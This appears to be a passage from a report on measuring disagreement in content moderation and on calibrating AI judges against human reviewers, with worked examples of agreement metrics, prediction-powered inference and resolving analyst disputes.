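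Panels also take time. Of the eight moderators Koshy and colleagues interviewed before building Venire, five worried about workload and three about delay. One said that after three days a post is gone and the answer no longer matters. Another suggested letting a moderator act at once and allowing the panel to reverse the decision later, which would suit any firm that can withdraw an output after releasing it. When six moderators later tried Venire, some used its prediction as a "gut check" on their own view. AI suggestions have strongly influenced people in other experiments, so it would be safer to show the prediction only after the moderator has voted.

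*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, autumn 2026) predicts disputes without any record of past votes. Wawer and Chudziak gave five copies of one language model different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. The researchers then compared the explanations as well as the decisions.

Human annotators disagreed most about posts where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. In one such post, the writer complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything. All five copies identified the degrading language and the political context, but they differed on which mattered more.

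On 1,000 posts, the method ranked a highly disputed post above a less disputed one 72% of the time. Its F1 score for finding the most disputed quarter was 0.59, compared with 0.51 using only the similarity between explanations. The method needs five model responses per post, which is much cheaper than asking five people.

Only 127 posts fell into the group with similar reasons and different decisions, so a company that escalated just these would miss at least 123 of the 250 most disputed posts. The method also can't distinguish disagreement over values from disagreement caused by an unclear post or carelessness, and nobody has tested it with professional moderators. Given Venire's results, a company might benefit more from using such predictions to find rules that need rewriting than from sending the disputed posts to a panel of three.

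### When people are the yardstick for an AI judge

Many firms now use an AI judge to assess most outputs and human reviewers to check the judge. If the judge matches a human expert 80% of the time and two experts match each other only 80% of the time, the judge is about as close to an expert as another expert would be. The firm should therefore report how well people agree with one another alongside how well the judge agrees with them, using the same cases and the same measure.

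Goldfarb and colleagues adopt this principle, using Krippendorff's alpha for both comparisons during calibration. In their abstract, however, they report alpha for the experts (0.72 for the neutrality of news answers) but F1 for the judge (0.86), so these numbers don't show whether the judge agrees with the experts as well as the experts agree with one another.

Keeping every verdict, instead of only the majority's, also helps. The dataset Kohli used has 100 human labels per item, and a 51–49 split produces the same majority answer as a 99–1 split, even though a judge that gets the 99–1 item wrong has made a much more obvious mistake. If 60% of reviewers pass a report, a judge that gives it a 60% chance of passing matches them exactly, while one that gives it 100% has a squared error of 0.16. If the firm had kept only the majority verdict, the overconfident judge would have looked better.

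If the judge is too lenient or too strict, the firm can correct its overall results with a small human sample. Ali and colleagues recommend a method called prediction-powered inference. The judge scores every output, people score a random sample of them, and the firm subtracts the average difference between the two on that sample:

$$\text{corrected result} = \bar f_{\text{all}} - \left(\bar f_{\text{sample}} - \bar h_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

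Here $\bar f$ is the judge's average score and $\bar h$ is the human reviewers' average score.

Suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 reports. In a random sample of 100, it passes 82 and the analysts pass 70, a difference of 12 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 80 − 12 = 68%.

The precision of this estimate depends on how often the judge and the analysts disagree. If their only disagreements are 12 reports that the judge passed and the analysts failed, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, compared with 9 if the firm used only the analysts' 100 verdicts. If the judge passed 21 reports that the analysts failed and failed 9 that they passed, the average difference is the same but the margin is about 10 points, so the firm would do better to use only the analysts' verdicts.

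The sample must be random, because if analysts check only the reports that look suspicious, the difference they find won't apply to the rest. The correction applies only to the overall pass rate, so it doesn't show which reports the judge got wrong. It also makes the judge's results match the analysts' standard, even if that standard is too lenient.

### From a divergence report to a remedy

Suppose two of the firm's three analysts separately review each of 200 market reports and reach different verdicts on 40. A manager reads those 40 reports, along with the analysts' notes and score ranges, and sorts them by the cause of the disagreement.

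| What the manager finds | Disputes | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges far apart, and notes that disagree about press releases | 18 | Rewrite the criterion on sources | One meeting |
| Wide ranges, and notes asking what the client wanted | 9 | Attach the client's brief | Almost none |
| C's total is a few points higher, with no particular criterion to blame | 8 | Adjust C's scores | Some analysis |
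| No visible cause | 5 | Ask a third reviewer | Five reviews |

The firm should start attaching the brief immediately, because doing so takes little effort. It should then rewrite the criterion on sources, which could prevent the most disputes. It has to decide whether a trade association's press release is an acceptable source, and it should ask what its clients need instead of adopting the view of whichever analyst argues best.

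The analysts should review a new batch of reports before the firm adjusts C's scores. C accepts press releases, so the new rule may remove part of C's apparent generosity, and an adjustment based on the old scores would then make C's scores too low. If the two changes worked perfectly, the disagreement rate would fall from 20% to 6.5%, but they probably won't prevent all 27 of the disputes they target. If C still scores higher than the others on all criteria, the firm can estimate the difference from the new batch and correct for it.

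The manager has read only the disputed reports. A senior reviewer should also check a random 20 of the 160 reports on which both analysts agreed, without seeing the analysts' verdicts, and compare any sales forecasts in them with actual sales. If three of the 20 verdicts are wrong, about 24 of the 160 probably are too. The firm would then need to correct a mistake that both analysts make and that affects more reports than any single cause in the table.
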